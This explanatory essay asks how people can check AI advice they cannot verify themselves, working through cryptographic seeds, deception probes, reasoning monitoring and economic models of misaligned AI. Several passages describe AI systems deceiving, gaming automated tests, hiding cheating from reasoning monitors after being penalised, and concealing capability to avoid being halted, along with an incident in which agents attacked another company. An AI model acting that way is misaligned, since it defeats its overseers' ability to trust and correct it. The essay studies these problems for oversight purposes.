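You can check the result without following this detective work. For the widely used curve P-256, you start the generator with the number 871696354, which is how computers record 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. You then divide its output into blocks of 160 bits, and the 1,842nd block is the seed that NIST published. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to verify the claim before paying a reward for the answer.

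The match can't be luck. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 10,000 blocks for each second would give about 2³⁹ possible seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ numbers of that length, so the chance that a seed made some other way would be among them is less than one in 10³⁶. This evidence is equally strong whether or not the AI that supplied it is trustworthy.

The seeds' origin alone does not show that the curves are safe. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had only about 2³⁰ curves to choose from, even if it had picked the most useful second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. The best-known theory of how it might have hidden a weakness required 2⁷⁰ curves. This rules out that theory, but it doesn't prove that the curves have no weakness. Roughly half of the valid seeds the procedure generates never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why. news.at's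 *P-256 und die NSA* adds that the seed of one less common curve remains unexplained.

### Is checking easier than doing?

If checking were always this much easier than finding the answer, people could safely hand over work that they can't do themselves. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that such outsourcing goes wrong by default. Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this argument would wrongly predict failure for most office work, in which people do things for others who could not do them. He said such work succeeds because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

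Wentworth thought most of these successes have other explanations. The client could have done the work themselves, only wanted to keep up appearances, or was buying something standard, like a simple will. Placebos easily fool patients, but medicine works fairly well because other doctors have some idea of what should help. Paulson pointed out that Tim Cook, then head of Apple, could not design an iPhone. Wentworth answered that a leader needs to be able to do any single piece of the work, not all of it, and guessed that Steve Jobs had been able to.

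A commenter called DirectedEvolution explained the successes better, arguing that a non-expert can buy expert work when the result is easy to evaluate, the reward is credible and the task is possible. Landing on the moon was extremely hard, but anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and come home, so President Kennedy could have offered a prize for it without knowing how to build a rocket. Louis XV had the money to reward a smallpox vaccine, but his doctors had no standard way to find out whether one worked. Wentworth mostly agreed, and added that people can learn to check more as their understanding improves.

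A buyer who can recognize bad work may also be unable to get good work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic tank business, paid for an app to keep track of customers. He could see that it was slow and buggy, but he couldn't tell which developer would have done better. In a market, he could fire one bad developer after another and still not find a good one.

A claim that something exists is usually easier to check than a claim that it doesn't. If an adviser says that a layer of silt runs under the embankment at a certain spot, the city can drill there. But if it says that there is no silt anywhere under 40 kilometres of embankment, the city might have to drill thousands of holes. The advisers' most important claims tend to be of the second kind, because "this defence is safe" means that it has no fatal flaw. A rival adviser that knows of a flaw can tell the city where to drill, which may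 reduce the search to one hole.

### How far checking reaches

In mathematics, independent checking reaches all the way from the axioms to the formal statement, and people only have to judge the meaning.

A software bug is easy to demonstrate with an input that makes the program fail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which let a program run but break a rule it was supposed to follow. A find counted only if Claude Mythos 5 supplied an input on which the faulty program and the repaired one gave different results. It found 11 bugs by reviewing the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule the code should obey. A city that buys software to run its floodgates can therefore make checking much more effective by writing down exactly what the gates must never do.

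Proving that no such bug exists is harder. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them per second would take more than 580 years. A formal proof can cover every input at once. Leonardo de Moura recalled in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that such proofs used to cost ten times as much as the program, so they made sense only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI should change this. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, and an AI did it in 11 days. But a proof about the gate software would still depend on the sensors working and the gates moving on command.

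To check a laboratory finding, someone has to repeat the experiment, and it matters what they change. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that a researcher won one bitcoin for breaking a 15-bit key with a quantum computer. Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer's output with random noise from an ordinary machine, and the rest of the program found the key in about as many attempts. A 15-bit key has only 32,768 possible values, so guessing was enough. Anyone could check that the key was correct, but it took a control experiment to show that the quantum computer had contributed nothing. An AI that explained why a clay sample failed might similarly be wrong about the cause, and a second laboratory would have to test similar clay without the supposed cause. This takes time and equipment, and it doesn't tell the city whether the sample was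 typical of its own ground.

People can check a forecast's data and arithmetic today, but only the outcome can test the forecast itself, and that test has all the limits of a track record. They can sometimes turn part of a forecast into a claim that can be proved or measured. For example, a proof could establish that the embankments will hold if the soil has a certain strength, and a laboratory could measure the strength of some samples. The city would still have to take the adviser's word for the soil that was not sampled.

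Advice on values or policy is the hardest to check. The city can check an adviser's claim that residents would rather lose the farmland than the salt marsh by asking them, but no experiment can settle whether people alive today should pay more to protect people born in sixty years. The council can look for contradictions, such as an adviser that gives future residents' interests great weight when those interests favour the barrier and very little when they don't. But a consistent adviser can still push values that nobody in the city holds.

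Real advice mixes all of these. If the case for the barrier needs ten claims to be true and the city has proved nine, the conclusion is still no more certain than the tenth.

### Evidence from inside the AI

When nobody can test what an AI says, it may still be possible to find out whether the AI believes it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know the diamond is gone but have learned to report only what the camera shows. Eliciting latent knowledge restates Christiano's problem of inaccessible information in a form that researchers can work on. Some propose ways to get the AI to report what it knows, and others look for cases in which those methods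 would fail.

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, DirectedEvolution had ChatGPT both propose solutions and find counterexamples to them. It suggested comparing the AI's explanations with the sensor data, or staging fake burglaries to find unreliable sensors. It then described how an untrustworthy AI could invent explanations or tamper with the sensors. None of this was new, but people could check the counterexamples fairly easily, even though they could not have verified that a proposal would always work.

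The simplest tool for looking inside a model is a probe. As the model answers, researchers record a list of its internal numbers, *h*. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

is close to 1 when the model is being deceptive and close to 0 when it is honest. The probe learns *w* and *b* from cases where the researchers already know which is which.

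Probes can work very well on cases like those. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested one on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, in situations such as hiding insider trading. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. False alarms are still a problem if deception is rare. Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive. The probe would catch nearly all 10 and also flag about 100 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

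It is much harder to show that a probe works on questions whose answers nobody knows. One method is to build a dishonest model on purpose. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful settings, and 75 per cent when it was trained on easy questions and tested on harder ones. This is encouraging for a city that can check only easy claims. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions and planted the dishonesty themselves. A model that became dishonest in training without anyone intending it might represent the truth differently.

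Another method needs no known answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched inside models for a quantity that behaves like truth, in that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. If "the embankments will hold" gets 70 per cent, "the embankments will not hold" should get 30 per cent. But other quantities, such as the council's opinion about the embankments, can be consistent in the same way. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that when a prompt mentioned what a character thought, the method could pick out the character's opinion instead of the truth.

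A probe also won't catch an adviser that is honestly mistaken about the river, because that adviser isn't lying. Outsiders can't use a probe unless the developer gives them access to the model's internal numbers. If customers drop every adviser that a probe flags, developers will tend to keep the models that pass, whether those models are honest or are dishonest in a way the probe doesn't detect. A city would do better to have an independent auditor keep some probes secret and out of training.

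Visible reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, is easier to read than a list of numbers. It can show that a model considered cheating, or how much of its effort went into checking its work. Researchers can test how complete this record is by planting something whose influence they can measure. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. So a suspicious passage is useful evidence, but the absence of one does little to show that nothing was wrong.

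OpenAI's o3-mini stopped mentioning its cheating once researchers penalised it, which shows how easily training can make a model's visible reasoning unreliable as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitoring frontier models, and that other methods can't yet fully replace it. A city should be less confident of keeping this check than any of the others described here.

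### Acting on claims that nobody can test

If every test fails, the council can still limit how much depends on the claim being true.

One way is to choose steps that it can reverse. The city could build embankments on extra-wide foundations, so that it can raise them later or join them to a barrier. Let *c* be the extra cost, *r* the chance that the original choice is wrong, *q* the chance that the city finds out while it can still change course, and *S* what it would save by changing. The flexible design is worth having if

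*rqS* > *c*.

With a 30 per cent chance of error, a saving of 400 million and an extra cost of 60 million, the reversible option is worth buying only if *q* is more than one half. If the mistake is about how fast the ground sinks, *q* could easily be that high. If only the great storm would reveal the mistake, *q* is close to zero, and the city would be paying 60 million for an option it will almost certainly never use. Reversible steps therefore protect people best against errors that will show up anyway.

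Small trials can reveal some errors sooner. Engineers could build 200 metres of the proposed embankment, enclose it and fill the enclosure to the height of a great flood. This would add the cost of the trial section and perhaps a year or two of delay, and it would not test the effects of forty years of ageing or several days of heavy waves. If an AI is going to run the gates, the city could give it one small gate, with a mechanical stop that limits how far it can open. The stop limits the damage even if the AI behaves well only during the trial, but it has to stay on for as long as the city doubts the AI, including on days when the gate should open further.

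The council can also refuse to act on claims it cannot test, but it will lose some good advice by doing so. Suppose an adviser's untestable recommendations are right nine times in ten, and following one gains the city 10 million if it is right and loses 40 million if it is wrong. Refusing them all would then forgo an average gain of 5 million per recommendation. If a wrong recommendation lost 200 million instead, following them would lose 11 million on average, and refusing would be better. A sensible rule should therefore depend on the worst loss the city could suffer, especially since a dishonest adviser can save its lies for the occasions when they do the most damage.

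The city can still flood if the council refuses both schemes. The council could repair the existing banks, improve flood warnings and stop people building on the lowest ground, all of which help whichever adviser is right. But suppose a flood with a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year would do 2 billion of damage that either scheme would prevent and these measures would not. Going without a scheme then costs the city an average of 10 million a year, so waiting five years for a better test makes sense only if the council expects that test to be worth at least 50 million.

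## Do prices and human bargaining power keep AI in line across an economy?

A council can refuse advice that it cannot test, but it will still operate in an economy full of AIs that it did not choose and does not monitor, including those used by its contractors and insurers. The market as a whole might restrain these AIs, either because neglecting useful work costs money or because AIs continue to depend on people.

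### How wages restrain a misaligned AI

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Gabor Pinter, 2026) models an economy of many small firms, each with an AI that has a fixed capacity *A*. The AI uses part of it, *a*, for useful work and the rest, *b*, for a task that earns a proxy score. The score was meant to track what the owner wants, but it doesn't. In a firm that designs embankments, for example, the AI could improve the designs (*a*) or find ways to get poor designs through the firm's automatic tests (*b*). The owner knows that the AI seeks high scores but can't dictate how it uses its capacity.

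The AI also cares about the firm's profit. It chooses *b* to maximise

*m*Π(*a*) + *ψ* ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀),

where Π(*a*) is the profit, *m* is the share of it that should survive economy-wide disasters, *ψ* is the weight on the proxy score, and *b*₀ controls how quickly extra diversion loses its appeal. If the AI diverts anything, it stops where

*m*Π′(*a*) = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*).

The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the AI diverts one more unit of capacity, and the right side is the proxy score the AI gains. If the left side is larger from the start, the AI diverts nothing, so an AI can have a bad goal without acting on it.

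Wages affect the left side. If AIs throughout the economy divert more capacity, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers at the old wage. Pinter assumes a fixed number of workers, and wages fall until all of them have jobs again. Lower wages make the AIs' remaining useful work more profitable, which discourages further diversion.

Wages alone have a modest effect. With the values from one of Pinter's examples, if a single firm's AI cuts its useful work by a fifth, the profit from one more unit of useful work rises by 16 per cent because that work is now scarcer in the firm. If all the AIs do the same, wages fall by about 4 per cent and the rise becomes 20 per cent, so the extra restraint comes at workers' expense. An AI that cared only about its scores would not be restrained by any of this, because it would divert everything regardless of profit.

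### When AIs expect a disaster

Diversion can also harm other firms, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In Pinter's model, a total diversion of *X* causes a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output, with probability

*q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. A higher *q* means a lower *m*, because firms can expect to keep less of their profit. But the disaster doesn't reduce the proxy score, since an AI that has passed its tests keeps its marks even if the firm later loses its income. An AI that expects a disaster therefore has less reason to do useful work. It diverts more capacity, which makes the disaster more likely.

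Expectations can then confirm themselves. With the same values as before, the economy can settle at either of two levels of diversion.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Expected share of profit that survives | 86% | 2% |
| Output before any loss (100 with no diversion) | 99 | 66 |

There is also an equilibrium at 35 per cent, but slightly different expectations would move the economy away from it. The example assumes a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output. If it destroyed only half, there would be only one equilibrium, according to a condition that Pinter derives. There would also be only one equilibrium if the chance of a disaster did not depend on diversion.

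These AIs act separately, but in practice a few companies might control the AIs in many firms. A large provider would notice that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion more attractive. If it controlled every firm's AI, and the risk of disaster were fixed, it would act as though the weight on the proxy score were two-thirds higher. But it would also notice that diversion endangers all its clients' profits. Having fewer, larger providers can therefore raise or lower diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

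Firms may also buy too much AI, because each ignores the wages and risks it imposes on the others. In another example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. The result can reverse when there are two industries. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce, its price rises, and the AIs that write software return to useful work.

### Paying for verification

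Owners in Pinter's model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that are harder to game, which lowers *ψ*. When all firms verify more, their AIs do more useful work, wages rise, and each owner gains less than expected. Without the risk of a common loss, people would therefore be better off if every firm spent slightly less on verification. With that risk, firms could be spending too much or too little, because a safer economy also benefits people other than the owner who pays for it.

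Pinter gets a clearer result for how firms divide their spending. In a stable equilibrium where firms choose for themselves, people would gain if every firm bought slightly less AI and spent the money on verification. Useful output would stay about the same at first, while diversion and the risk of disaster would fall. This assumes that verification works, and a hidden test of an embankment design, for example, helps only if somebody knows how a good design would behave in the great storm.

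Nobody has measured how much capacity AIs divert, so Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, to estimate the main quantities for 10,000 imaginary software firms. Their central estimates imply that AIs divert 1.0 to 6.6 per cent of capacity, that the chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent a year, and that there is only one equilibrium. But the low diversion comes mostly from the models' own answers, since the risk of a common loss adds at most 0.13 percentage points to it. In two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied, the chance of disaster was about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter also found that one combination of values within the ranges from a single response produces three equilibria. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and AIs' opinions about how much AIs misbehave are weak evidence either way.

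### What people have to bargain with

In Pinter's economy, people own the firms and receive all the wages and profits, however badly the AIs behave. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens when AIs and people instead divide resources by bargaining. In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which both sides do better than they would alone.

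Before AI, people had all the resources. Suppose AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a third of them to be as well off as before. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. If *θ* is 0.5, human cooperation doubles the AI's output, and even an AI that cared nothing for people would give up as much as half of the resources to keep it. In general, an AI of this kind and people can both gain only if

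*θ* < 1 − max(*x_h*, *x̄*),

where *x_h* is the share that leaves people as well off as before, and *x̄* is the share that keeps human labour and institutions going. If *x_h* is 1/3 and *x̄* is smaller, *θ* must be below 2/3.

The table uses Mohseni's formula for human welfare, 1 − e^(−3*x*) for a share *x*, which gives 0.63 for life before AI.

| AI's output without people | Largest share it would give up | Human welfare at that share |
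|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 100% | none | 0 |

The condition does not include the AI's capability, so an AI that becomes a thousand times more productive will still give up the same share if it needs people as much as before. But Mohseni assumes more capable AIs will need people less, for example once robots can build and run the whole supply chain for computing.

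People may not get a good deal even when one exists. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if it failed, which could be less than they had before AI. Suppose failure would leave them with half their earlier welfare, because AIs would outbid them for land and energy. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could then offer them little more than that half. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that was good for both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

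People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. Let *γ* be the damage as a fraction of the AI's full output. An uncaring AI will leave people as well off as before only if the share they need is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Once the AI needs nothing from people, they must therefore be able to destroy more than a third of what it could produce. Destroying 50 units removes half the output of an AI that produces 100, but only 5 per cent of the output of one that produces 1,000.

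### What competition can and can't add

Competition among AIs can improve the terms people get. Suppose several AIs want to work with the same population, but only one can. Each will bid until winning is worth no more than losing, so people get the full value of their cooperation, which is a share of 1 − *θ* of the resources. That share shrinks as AIs need human help less. People would get half of the resources if *θ* were 0.5 but only a tenth if it were 0.9, and extra bidders would not change that.

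People weaken their bargaining position when they compete with one another. If any of twenty towns can supply the technicians an AI needs, the towns will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without a deal. Workers can avoid this by bargaining together. Whoever controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, may also do well for a long time. In one of Mohseni's calculations, such a group, making up 5 per cent of the population, stays better off than before AI until *θ* reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. The other 95 per cent need the AI to care about them at a much lower *θ*, largely because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

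Once people lose their bargaining power, they depend on how much the AI cares about them, which the model represents as the weight it puts on their welfare instead of its own output. With the numbers above, a fully independent AI must give people a weight of at least 35 per cent if it produces 1 unit from all the resources, and 98 per cent if it produces 100. The percentages depend on how one measures the two payoffs. The upward trend depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with what people would gain from them.

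### The case that people stay needed or protected

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people might keep good jobs even if AI does everything better. Suppose the same amount of computing can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200. It still makes sense to use the AI for engineering and the human for medicine, because using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering for a $1,000 appointment. This principle, called comparative advantage, can protect wages as long as something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people.

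Smith says this is possible but not certain. Computing power is a limit specific to AI, but people need energy too. If AI owners could keep turning more energy into more AI, they might bid energy prices up beyond what people could pay, much as cars took over the urban land that horses needed. Smith therefore favours some limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, not that they add enough. In the medical example, they add $200 to a total of $2,200, or 9 per cent. An uncaring AI would not give up a third of its resources for that. It might give up a twentieth, which would be enough if AI made resources twenty times as productive in human hands. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists AIs demanding to own their means of production as a separate worry. So Smith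 could be right about wages in an economy that people own, and Mohseni could be right about an economy in which AIs bargain for themselves.

Others have different reasons for thinking people will stay needed or in charge. According to Mohseni, OpenAI's Sam Altman expects people to have a lasting advantage because people care about other people, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people keep bargaining power as long as AI complements their work. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AIs to stay subservient because humans set their goals.

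Robin Hanson, who also saw little reason to fear agency failure from smarter agents, puts more trust in law. *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep peace with others who differ from them. In a 2009 post that Mohseni cites, Hanson suggested that people could live on income from their property if everyone, including AIs, accepted the same law.

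The idea that property law would protect people is most plausible if AIs need that law to protect themselves from one another. Seizing people's land might then make every AI's property less secure, which would deter the AIs even if people had no power. Mohseni's bargaining model leaves this possibility out because it mostly treats the AIs as a single party. But the AIs could instead agree on a law that protected only AIs. Mohseni adds that once people can't enforce the law, they depend either on an AI enforcer that cares about them or on AIs with a built-in constraint, which is a form of alignment. Property law also protects people better against theft than against bad advice, because a court can see that a house has changed hands but not that an adviser persuaded its owner to sell for too little.

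### When checking becomes the scarce resource

To keep some leverage, people must supply something that AIs cannot easily replace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that this will be verification, since AI makes work cheap to produce while checking it takes experienced people's time. In its model, the cost of checking a task is

*wt*/*S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before the result shows whether the work was good, and *S* is the checker's experience. Checking a sixty-year forecast therefore costs sixty times as much as checking a one-year forecast, because the checker is responsible for the result throughout.

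A firm may still use AI where checking costs more than it is willing to pay, especially if others would bear most of the harm. The model measures the harmful output as

(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of AI work, *s* is the share that people can affordably check, and *τ* is how well aligned the AIs are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of work, 40 per cent of it checkable and *τ* at 0.9, the harmful output is 60 units. If the amount of work grows tenfold and the checkable share falls to 20 per cent, it rises to 800.

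The supply of people who can check AI's work well may shrink just as firms need more of them. People gain experience by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experts' corrections also become training data that help AIs replace those experts. If many people could check equally well, they would undercut one another, so most of the bargaining power would go to the few who are hard to replace.

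Using AIs as auditors seems an obvious solution, but it can create false confidence. In the model, alignment needs constant maintenance and settles at

*τ* = *T* / (*T* + *ηG*),

where *T* is the amount of human oversight, *G* is the gap between what AIs can do and what people can check, and *η* is how strongly that gap makes alignment drift. If *T* and *G* are both 0.5 and *η* is 1, alignment is 0.5. Suppose that AI auditors appear to halve the gap, but the blind spots they share with the AIs they check make *η* five times as large. Alignment then falls to 0.29, while the firm's records show that more of its work has passed a check.

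If the shared blind spots did not quite double *η*, the same auditors would improve alignment. The argument therefore depends on the size of this penalty, which existing measurements of correlated errors do not show.

### What perfect checking would change

If people could check everything an AI says and does, instantly and at no cost, verification would no longer be scarce, and nobody would need AI auditors. Two of Mohseni's results would also change. One is that even well-aligned AIs hide their ability if people would halt any AI they recognised as very capable, and if the AIs lose little by hiding it and value being allowed to continue. Perfect tests would reveal that ability.

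Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned variants leave people a third of their resources while misaligned ones leave nothing. The misaligned variants then spread faster unless penalties take more than a third of their resources on average. Even if each penalty takes everything, misaligned variants must be caught more than one time in three. Perfect checking would make that easy, as long as people still had the power to punish.

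But being able to check what AIs say would not by itself give people more bargaining power. The exchange condition and the limit on what competing AIs will pay would stay the same, and human suppliers would still undercut one another. An AI could prove to the council that it no longer needed the city's workers, and the council would still have nothing to offer it.

Pinter's owners already know what their AIs want, so their problem is mainly controlling them. Checking would help only if the owners could then stop the AIs from diverting capacity or take away the reward for doing so. Otherwise, the AIs could still divert capacity and cause a common loss, even if everyone could see it happening.

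Wages restrain an AI through its own interest in profit, so no one has to check anything. But they discourage only conduct that lowers profit. An AI that neglects its work designing embankments may cost its firm money this year, but a false forecast about a great storm costs the firm nothing until the storm comes, so a change in wages gives the AI no reason to forecast honestly.
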